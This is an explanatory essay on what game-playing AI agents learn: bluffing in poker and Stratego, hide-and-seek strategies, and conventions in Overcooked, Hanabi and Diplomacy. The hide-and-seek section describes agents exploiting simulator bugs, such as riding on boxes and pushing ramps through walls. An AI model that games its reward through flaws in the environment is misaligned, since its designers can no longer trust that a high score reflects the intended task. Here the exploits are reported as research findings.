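Nim has no hidden information, so it never rewards bluffing. In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a small poker game that does reward bluffing. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. After either player bets, the other can fold and lose the pot or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

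Betting with the jack is a bluff, because the jack cannot win if the opponent calls. At equilibrium, the second player

- always bets or calls with the king;
- calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, and otherwise never bets with it;
- folds the jack after a bet, but bluffs with it a third of the time after a check.

The table shows the first player's average winnings in chips against this opponent, assuming good play afterwards.

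| First player's card | After betting | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |

For example, a player who bets with the jack loses 2 chips to a king. Against a queen, the player loses 2 chips a third of the time and wins 1 chip the rest of the time, which averages out to zero. Since the opponent is equally likely to hold either card, the average is −1, the same as for checking. The first player should always check with the queen, and each card is equally likely, so the value of the game is

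(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18

The first player therefore loses one eighteenth of a chip per hand on average, however often they bluff with the jack. But they can't choose that rate entirely freely, because the opponent could take advantage of a badly chosen mix. Suppose the opponent holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. The two are equally good when a quarter of the bets are bluffs, so the first player has to bet with the king three times as often as with the jack. Nobody can bet with the king more than 100% of the time, so the bluffing rate can be anything from 0 to 1/3. (The first player also has to adjust how often they call with the queen.)

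At a rate of 0, the first player never opens with a bet. At 1/3, they bet with every king and a third of their jacks. The first strategy would look timid and the second aggressive, but both are perfect play. Theory therefore determines the result of the game but only part of the playing style. Similarly, AlphaZero's training runs produced different preferred defences to the Ruy Lopez.

The second player has no such freedom. If the second player never bluffed after a check but otherwise kept to the strategy above, the first player could safely fold the queen to any bet, and would win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. So we can predict that well-trained agents will bluff with the jack a third of the time in the second seat, but not how often they will bluff with it in the first.

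The training method may determine which of several equally good strategies an agent adopts. Many methods reward an agent for varying its actions, to keep it from settling on a narrow strategy too early. In Kuhn poker, such a reward would probably lead to a bluffing rate between the extremes of 0 and 1/3, because at either extreme the first player always does the same thing with the king.

### Bluffing in full-size poker

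Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, is too large for anyone to write out an equilibrium by hand. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, the program Libratus beat four leading players in 2017, and Pluribus later won at six-player tables.

Pluribus learned without human games, starting with random play against copies of itself. After a hand, it worked out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, then chose the better ones more often. This is enough to produce bluffing. If opponents fold too often, betting with a weak hand does better than folding it, so the program bets with more weak hands until opponents start to call.

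Theory helps less in six-player poker than in Kuhn poker. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will break even on average, so Pluribus was judged mainly by its play against professionals. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Pluribus, reported in *Science* in 2019 that it came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

They also compared Pluribus's play with two pieces of conventional advice. Professionals advise against limping, which means entering a hand by matching the minimum bet instead of raising. Pluribus independently confirmed this advice when it tried limping early in its training and gradually gave it up, except in the seat where the rules already require the player to put in half the minimum bet.

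Professionals also tend to regard the "donk bet" as a mistake. A player makes a donk bet by opening a new round with a bet after only calling in the round before. Players in that position usually check and let the previous raiser act. Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals did.

The advice against limping follows fairly clearly from the rules, since a player who limps gives up the chance to win the pot at once. People may check to the raiser partly to keep the game manageable, because otherwise they would have to balance their strong and weak hands across one more kind of bet. But Pluribus's donk bets might also be just one of several equally good options, like the jack bets in Kuhn poker, and we can't determine which explanation is right from its winnings alone.

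### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where enemy pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks, and the higher-ranked piece usually wins. According to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, there are more than 10^66 ways to set up the pieces, compared with about 1,000 possible two-card starting hands in poker.

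A Stratego player can bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were strong, which works for the same reason as in Kuhn poker. If opponents always ran from a chasing piece, chasing with weak pieces would carry no risk, and if they never believed the bluff, the weak pieces would be lost. One of the researchers behind the latest Stratego agent told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it".

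DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, was the first program to play Stratego at the level of strong human players. DeepMind trained it to approach an equilibrium, which Google DeepMind (2022) described as impossible to exploit over time. Straka and colleagues group its training method with others that use a penalty to keep self-play stable. The penalty resembles human regularisation, but it keeps the agent close to its own earlier policies rather than to human play.

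The Decoder reports that DeepNash learned to bluff by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. Der Spiegel's *Künstliche Intelligenz trickst nun sogar besser als Menschen* describes how it chased a higher-ranking piece with a lower one, which hid the location of its own strongest pieces. It also sacrificed pieces to find the opponent's most dangerous ones. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) notes that people often make such decisions too. DeepNash won 84% of its games against people and ranked among the top three players on the online platform Gravon. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, helped develop and evaluate it, so the expert view of its play was not entirely independent.

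A much stronger and cheaper agent, Ataraxos, followed. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of reaching a far superhuman level at a few thousand dollars. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). It uses one network to set up its pieces, another to move them, and a third to estimate what the hidden enemy pieces are. Before a move, it generates several likely arrangements of those pieces and tests its options against them.

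Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew four and lost one. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to study the program between games. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) adds that Ataraxos won 39 games and lost two against leading players at the world championship.

Ataraxos's makers compared its play with that of experienced competitors. According to *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (Spider's Web, 2026), it used some popular human bluffs less often than people do and took risks that experienced players usually avoid. It also kept pieces that people often sacrifice earlier, and played more aggressively when losing. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, told MIT that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't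 overreact and give away its other secrets.

These descriptions come from the program's makers, and Spider's Web gives no rates for the different bluffs, but they fit what we would expect from theory. Ataraxos had no human games to copy but still bluffed, because a player whose moves always reveal the truth is easy to beat. It was much harder to predict how often it would use a particular bluff. People may use the popular ones too often, or several ways to mislead an opponent may be equally good. The researchers also pushed the agent to vary its setups and moves during training, which could have influenced its final style.

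An agent can learn to bluff in small steps, because each extra bluff pays as long as opponents fold too often. In Kuhn poker, a bet with the jack gains half a chip on average against an opponent who never calls with the queen. An agent can't learn Nim's parity rule in small steps like this, because applying it to all heaps but one is no better than guessing. Most people probably wouldn't discover the rule by playing either, but they can learn it in a few minutes from someone who knows it and then apply it to any number of heaps. How easily people learn a strategy is therefore a poor guide to whether a strong agent will find it.

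## Hide-and-seek and capture the flag: new worlds and tests of transfer

Unlike Nim or chess, a newly invented world has neither a known best strategy nor a record of human games. OpenAI built such a world for hide-and-seek in 2019, so its agents had no human games to copy. DeepMind's agents played capture the flag, an established video game, but they saw no human games and played on randomly generated maps.

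### The hide-and-seek playground

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated play area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The network receives the position, speed and size of the objects in view, not an image.

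A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At every later step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for straying too far outside the area, but get nothing for using boxes or ramps. With a discount factor of 0.998, a reward at the last step is worth about 62% as much as one at the first, so agents can benefit from preparing early.

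OpenAI brought human knowledge into the hide-and-seek game mainly through the objects it provided. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the goal was to see how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools. OpenAI therefore gave them useful objects, including at least three long boxes that make good walls.

### Six strategies

The agents learned by self-play and went through six stages:

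| Strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on boxes to reach shelters | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later still |

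These counts are approximate. In another measurement, the standard agent needed 132 million games to learn to lock the ramps away.

An example with invented numbers shows how one team's strategy can push the other to develop a new one. If seekers can see a hider during 80% of the 144 scoring steps, the hiders score 144 × (0.2 − 0.8), or about −86. A secure shelter raises their score to 144. If the seekers then learn to climb in after 60 steps, the hiders' score falls to 60 − 84 = −24, and they benefit from using part of the preparation time to deal with the ramps.

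Most of this order follows from the game. Seekers have little use for ramps until hiders build shelters, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps that seekers never use. People would probably go through similar stages but might skip some, because a person can look at a ramp and guess how an opponent will use it. The agents learned to defend against ramps only after seekers had used them.

All three training runs shown in the paper reached the six stages, but changes to the world could prevent some of them. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages appeared, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. In a simpler world where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. We could have predicted that hiders would keep the ramp from the seekers, but their method depended on the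 details of the world.

### Playing the game and exploiting the simulator

Agents build shelters, climb over walls with ramps and hide ramps from the other team, as a child might. Seekers also ride on boxes, moving them while standing on top, which a child could not do with a real box. A seeker uses a locked ramp to get on top of a box, grabs the box and pushes itself forward, and the box moves with it. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground.

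Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. OpenAI said it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. The designers had wanted strategies that a person might try, but *AI Finds A Way* describes two more exploits. In an early version without boundaries, hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the outer wall.

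Pushing a ramp through a wall serves the same purpose as locking it far away, and the reward does not distinguish a clever move from a bug. People who play video games also exploit bugs, so human players might have learned to ride the boxes too. Baker and colleagues report no games with people, so we cannot tell. These exploits show that the simulated world differs from ours, but they are weaker evidence that the agents learn differently from people.

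Agents can also surprise their designers without exploiting a bug. In another version, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

### Did the agents learn what a shelter is?

To test what the agents could transfer from hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues trained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For comparison, they trained two other groups of agents on the same tasks. One group started from scratch, and the other had first trained on curiosity alone. The curious agents had received a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a situation, where N is the number of times they had reached it, so new situations earned the largest rewards.

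| Task | Result of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Watch six boxes move out of sight and say how many went each way | slightly worse than curiosity |
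| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tasks, but only slightly. On the last task, agents that had built shelters in millions of games took slightly longer to learn to build one around a cylinder than agents that had never built anything.

An agent with a general idea of a shelter would know to block every line of sight to whatever is inside. An agent with a narrower routine might just push a box into the nearest gap during the preparation phase and lock it. Both approaches work in hide-and-seek, but the routine is much less useful when there is no preparation phase and the agent has to hide a cylinder. The result suggests that the agents had learned something closer to the routine.

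Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones, so the advantage in putting boxes on marked sites probably did not come from building shelters. Memory did improve, with agents from the last stage doing 20% better than those from the first at locking a box and returning.

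The researchers suspect that the agents reused general features of the world, such as where objects are, but that their skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse. The test may also have made those skills hard to use because it replaced the network's final layer, so the agents had to relearn how to turn the network's internal representations into actions. The earlier layers could still have represented shelter without helping the agents much.

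The routines also worked in different layouts. Without further training, the agents coped with four to six hiders or up to four ramps, and their results got worse only gradually. But they gained little when the goal changed.

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) suggests that agents transfer what they learn between puzzles better when given explicit descriptions of objects. The hide-and-seek agents already had such descriptions, so descriptions alone are evidently not enough.

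### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the experiment with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a model already trained on large amounts of human data. The agents see computer-generated images and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they write down lessons for the next. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round (about 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (about 50 games).

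The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, but the researchers warn against using these figures to compare learning speed directly. The new agents started with human knowledge of what walls and ramps are for and mainly had to learn to handle them. Their training data may even have included descriptions of OpenAI's experiment. Their success shows how much prior human knowledge helps, but it is little evidence of whether an agent without that knowledge would find the same strategies.

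The project also ran agents in four other worlds, including one where two dogs herd sheep. Results improved between the first round and the last in all four, but the project did not report a test of transfer, which would have shown whether lessons from hide-and-seek helped in any of them.

### Capture the flag from pixels

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind's agents on a version of the 1999 shooting game Quake III Arena. A player scores by carrying the flag from the opponents' base to their own, where their own team's flag must be in place. A player can also tag an opponent, who drops any flag they are carrying and returns to base after a delay.

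The agents saw a first-person view like a human player's, at a resolution of 84 by 84 pixels, and chose an action 15 times a second. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. They chose which events were initially rewarded or penalized, and training adjusted the amounts. Thirty agents trained together, and weaker ones periodically copied a stronger one's network and rewards, sometimes with small random changes.

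These rewards mattered because the agents were short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that is 69 decisions, or 4.6 seconds, away is worth about half its full value. If carrying a flag home takes 20 seconds, the reward for scoring is worth about 5% of its full value when the player sets off.

### How behaviours rose and fell

To find recurring behaviours automatically, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible or which room the player was in. A neural network compressed each piece into a short list of numbers, and a statistical method sorted these lists into 32 groups. They could then count how often each group appeared at different points in training.

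Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, a well-known human tactic, became common early in training. Following a teammate became common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

The late return to defence resembles the shift towards patience in StarCraft II and Dota 2, but changing rewards could explain it. Early on, the agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later, this reward shrank and the penalty for letting the opponents score doubled. Because winning agents were more likely to be copied, the change in rewards probably reflects what wins games, but we can't treat the rewards and the behaviour as two separate discoveries.

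The researchers also compared how often agents and people showed each behaviour, using the Hellinger distance:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(pq))

Here p is the agent's share of time in one group and q is the human share. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two players have no behaviour in common. The agent was closest to people after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games, so further training made its behaviour less human-like. Leela Zero similarly learned a human reply in the corner of the Go board and later stopped playing it.

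The researchers looked for human concepts in the network using simple probes like those later used on AlphaZero. The network first represented information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and its teammate. One artificial neuron was active only when the teammate held the flag.

### Naming behaviours after the fact

People who watched the agents chose terms such as "shelter" and "following a teammate" because the behaviour looked familiar. These terms can suggest a purpose that the behaviour does not establish. For example, two agents running along the same corridor may look like a player and an escort, but both may just be heading for the same flag.

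Baker and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents locked. These numbers changed as the new strategies appeared. But the researchers acknowledge that distance alone doesn't show which way an object moved. A rise in locked boxes could mean that hiders were building shelters or that they were keeping boxes away from seekers.

The program grouped behaviours in capture the flag without using names, and people named some of the groups afterwards. People also chose the 56 features it used, which describe flags, bases and teammates, so the groups were likely to make sense to a human player. This is less of a problem for the Hellinger distance, which compares agents with people without using the groups' names. The distance still depends on the chosen features, though, and could miss differences in aim or timing within a group.

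A transfer test can check whether the name given to a strategy describes what an agent has learned. An agent that has learned "shelter building" should learn to build a new shelter faster than a beginner, but the hide-and-seek agents did not. The capture-the-flag agents did better on their test, in which DeepMind removed the opponents and had pairs of agents fetch flags. They scored 37 flags per match without further training, compared with 44 for agents trained on this task and 14 for the game's built-in bots. This suggests they had learned to find their way around new maps and collect flags, but the task was much closer to their original game than building a shelter around the cylinder was to hide-and-seek.

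### Human partners and opponents

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents with 40 people experienced in first-person games, mixing people and agents within teams. On maps new to both, pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents.

Some of the agents' advantage came from better aim. They landed 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded faster to opponents who came into view. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

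Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they could beat the agents consistently by studying the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. On changing maps, the testers won only 25% of games even after 12 hours of practice.

The agents could also play alongside people they had never met. A person partnered with an agent had about a 5% chance of beating two agents, while two people never beat two agents in the tournament. As in Dota 2, the agent's skill may have made up for poor coordination, and partners could mostly respond to what they saw. Partners with different conventions would struggle more in a game where they must agree on what a move means.

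## Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy: agents that cannot play with people

Partners must coordinate more closely in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen, Hanabi, a card game built on hints, and the board game Diplomacy than in capture the flag. They have to make matching choices or interpret a move the same way.

### Why self-play can miss the human convention

Suppose two cooks carry ingredients around a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen. They can both walk clockwise, both walk anticlockwise, or both stand still and pass things across the counter, which is a little slower. If they choose differently, they get in each other's way and deliver nothing. With invented numbers, they deliver this many soups:

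| | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Pass across the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pass across the counter | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Two Overcooked players might deliver 10 soups, the most possible, when they walk in the same direction and none when they walk in opposite directions. If an agent and its copy happen to walk clockwise 51% of the time early in self-play, walking clockwise brings 5.1 soups on average and walking anticlockwise 4.9. Training then makes clockwise more common, which increases its advantage. A second training run may settle on anticlockwise by chance. The agents from these two runs would each deliver 10 soups with their own copies but none with each other. Both directions earn the same reward, so self-play is no more likely to produce the one that people use.

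Wrong assumptions about people do less harm in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games in which the agent assumes the human will play optimally. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points, but a human mistake leaves them both with 1.

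### Overcooked with copies and with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, including a cramped one where players easily collide and one where neither player can make and serve a soup alone.

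They recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of them to train an imitation policy. Then they trained an agent by reinforcement learning, mostly with this imitation policy as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in groups of three that learned together. They trained a second imitation policy on the other half of the recordings and used it in place of people in the first tests.

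The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. With the stand-in, they struggled to match even the plain imitation policy, while the agent trained with a model of people scored much higher. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the drop. It lowers the best score a team can reach, but an agent trained directly with the stand-in also did much better than the self-play agents.

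Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a model of people beat both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With these games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

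One kitchen had two pots, but the self-play agent had learned to use only one. It waited for its human partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with a model of people more readily followed its partner's route.

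This agent may have done better because it had learned about people, or because it had trained with a partner less predictable than a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but later work makes it look more plausible.

### Varied partners without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues developed a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that chance would lead them to different conventions. They kept three copies of each agent: one from before training, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished one. Then they trained a new agent with these 96 copies as partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to their conventions.

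This agent had never seen a human game, but in a trial with 114 people, teams with it delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained to play with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred it as a partner. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human-model agent, because its model was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen.

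The less skilled partners were essential. With a simulated human partner, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but 4.7 if its training partners were all fully trained. People often stand still while they think, which a fully trained agent rarely does. The number of partners mattered less. The agent delivered 8.4 soups when training started with 4 self-play agents instead of 32, and 10.8 with 128.

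In kitchens with two pots, the agent used both almost equally, as people do, while agents trained by other methods used one much more than the other. The agent learned this without copying anyone, probably because an agent that adapts to many partners has to use whichever pot is free. It needed only to recognise what its partner was doing, not to find the human convention in advance.

Fictitious co-play works only if the training partners cover what people might do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where players can cook onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play partners therefore all cook onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. Adding more self-play partners would not help, because they would all maximise the same reward.

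*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that deliberately produces different conventions by looking for policies that score well with their own copies but badly with one another. In a trial with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the CoMeDi agent did better (p = 0.045) than an expert human partner, whose teams averaged 3.25. The convention that ordinary self-play found was the best match for people's behaviour in only about half of the situations where conventions mattered.

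Designers can also vary the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen and suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle many. An agent that always plays in the same ring-shaped kitchen can learn to walk clockwise. In thousands of different kitchens, it would need a more general rule, such as giving way to a partner who is carrying soup, and people may well use the same rule.

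*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested six methods with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens. CECP, which trains with both varied partners and varied environments, did best, beating fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and CEC, an earlier method based on varied environments. So training across many environments, without human data, can produce agents that cooperate well with people, but varied partners still seem to help. The evidence comes from one game, in which a player can usually see what the partner is trying to do.

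### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, partners have to communicate. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other can see. Together, they try to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three wrong plays.

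Hints are too few to describe every card, so players give them extra meaning. Two people might agree to hint "green" only when the green card is safe to play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for agents, notes that people also do well without agreeing on a full set of conventions.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but only 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

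Their remedy, other-play, relabels the game for each player at random during training. One player's red may be the other's blue, so a code based on a particular colour stops working. The agent learns to maximise

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, φ would swap clockwise and anticlockwise half the time. An agent that always walks clockwise would then average 5 soups, while passing across the counter would still yield 9. Other-play agents would therefore use the counter, the one option that successful self-play agents would avoid because it yields fewer soups. Hu and colleagues tested a similar game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one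 is worth 0.9. Independently trained other-play agents all chose the 0.9-point lever, while self-play agents mostly failed to match.

In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score of separately trained agents playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, they scored 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent in this trial came from a better version of the method and scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so agents from separate runs can evidently share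 conventions that people do not.

Relabelling colours does not prevent every private code. One other-play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play by learning a wider set of transformations that leave an agent's score nearly unchanged, so the designer does not have to list them.

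### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed arbitrary codes in another way, which they illustrate with a small game. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can switch on a lamp for free, or pay 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. (Either player can also quit for a small reward.)

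Self-play agents use the lamp as a code, but a lit lamp means "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others. When agents from different runs are paired, they therefore score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob interprets Alice's past actions as if she had chosen them at random, although both players still plan to play well from then on. Bob can learn nothing about the pet from a lamp lit at random, so Alice learns to remove the barrier instead, and they reliably earn 5.

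In Hanabi, a level 1 agent trained this way takes the hint "green" to mean only that the card is green. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, so it can infer that a hint probably concerns a useful card. Each further level builds on the one below. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has a unique solution for a given starting policy, so separate runs should arrive at nearly the same conventions.

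| Training | With its own copy | With separately trained agents | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent that uses no conventions scores about three points lower when playing with a copy of itself, but it is a much better partner for the bot. The bot learned from games on an online platform and is only a stand-in for people, who might adapt to an unfamiliar partner. The self-play agents also used different network designs, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest.

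More levels do not always help, since level 2 did best with the bot in three-player games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared these agents with people more directly. It calculated how likely each card was to be playable, given only the hints and the cards in view. If a player's cards should succeed 60% of the time on this basis but succeed 80%, conventions account for the other 20 percentage points.

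People and agents shared some conventions, but people used conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did. On the shared conventions, people did no better than level 2.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling at least 18. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another player's unit, which strengthens its attack or defence. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they intend to help. The total score is fixed, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five.

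Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games or shaped rewards. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. They then used the same method for the full game. A single agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did badly against six agents trained on human games.

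The two results together suggest that each group had its own conventions and that a newcomer who did not follow them did badly. If DORA were simply weak, a lone opponent should have done better against six copies of it. Bakhtin and colleagues regard the results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. The two-player version used the same map and nearly the same rules, so the difficulty seems to come from having potential allies rather than from the complexity of the orders.

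### Keeping an agent close to people

One might hope to solve this by starting self-play from a policy that imitates people. This improved DORA's results with human-like agents, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that such agents still drift away from human conventions. It therefore uses human regularisation throughout training. Each player i maximises

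uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term, uᵢ, is the player's expected reward when it follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The policy τᵢ imitates people, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy is from the imitation policy:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. D is zero if the two policies are identical, and it becomes large if the player often chooses actions that people rarely choose.

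If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B brings 0.1 more reward. The agent then chooses B this often:

| Weight λ | Probability of order B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
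| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0 | 100% |

The agent copies even people's mistakes if the penalty has a very large weight, and it can settle on conventions like DORA's if the weight is zero. If both orders bring the same reward, the agent keeps the human split of 90% to 10% at any weight above zero. A small penalty can therefore preserve a human convention where several are equally good and still let the agent correct clear mistakes.

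*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had tested this idea in Diplomacy by adding the penalty to an agent's search during play. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy but scored much higher.

The later agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play with the penalty. During its planning, each simulated player drew a different value of λ. Players with a high λ stayed close to human play, while those with a low λ pursued reward more freely. Diplodocus acted with a low λ, so it could model others as human-like while making fewer human mistakes.

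Researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. DORA had failed in the same arrangement, with human-like agents in place of the people. The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. All players were anonymous, so people could not easily identify the program and attack it together.

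The tournament shows that human regularisation can produce an agent that plays well against people. It does not show that Diplomacy itself leads agents to human conventions, because the penalty kept Diplodocus close to those conventions. In the usual version, players also negotiate in words, and Diplodocus's developers point out that agents trained only with their own copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

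## Driving: how much human data is needed

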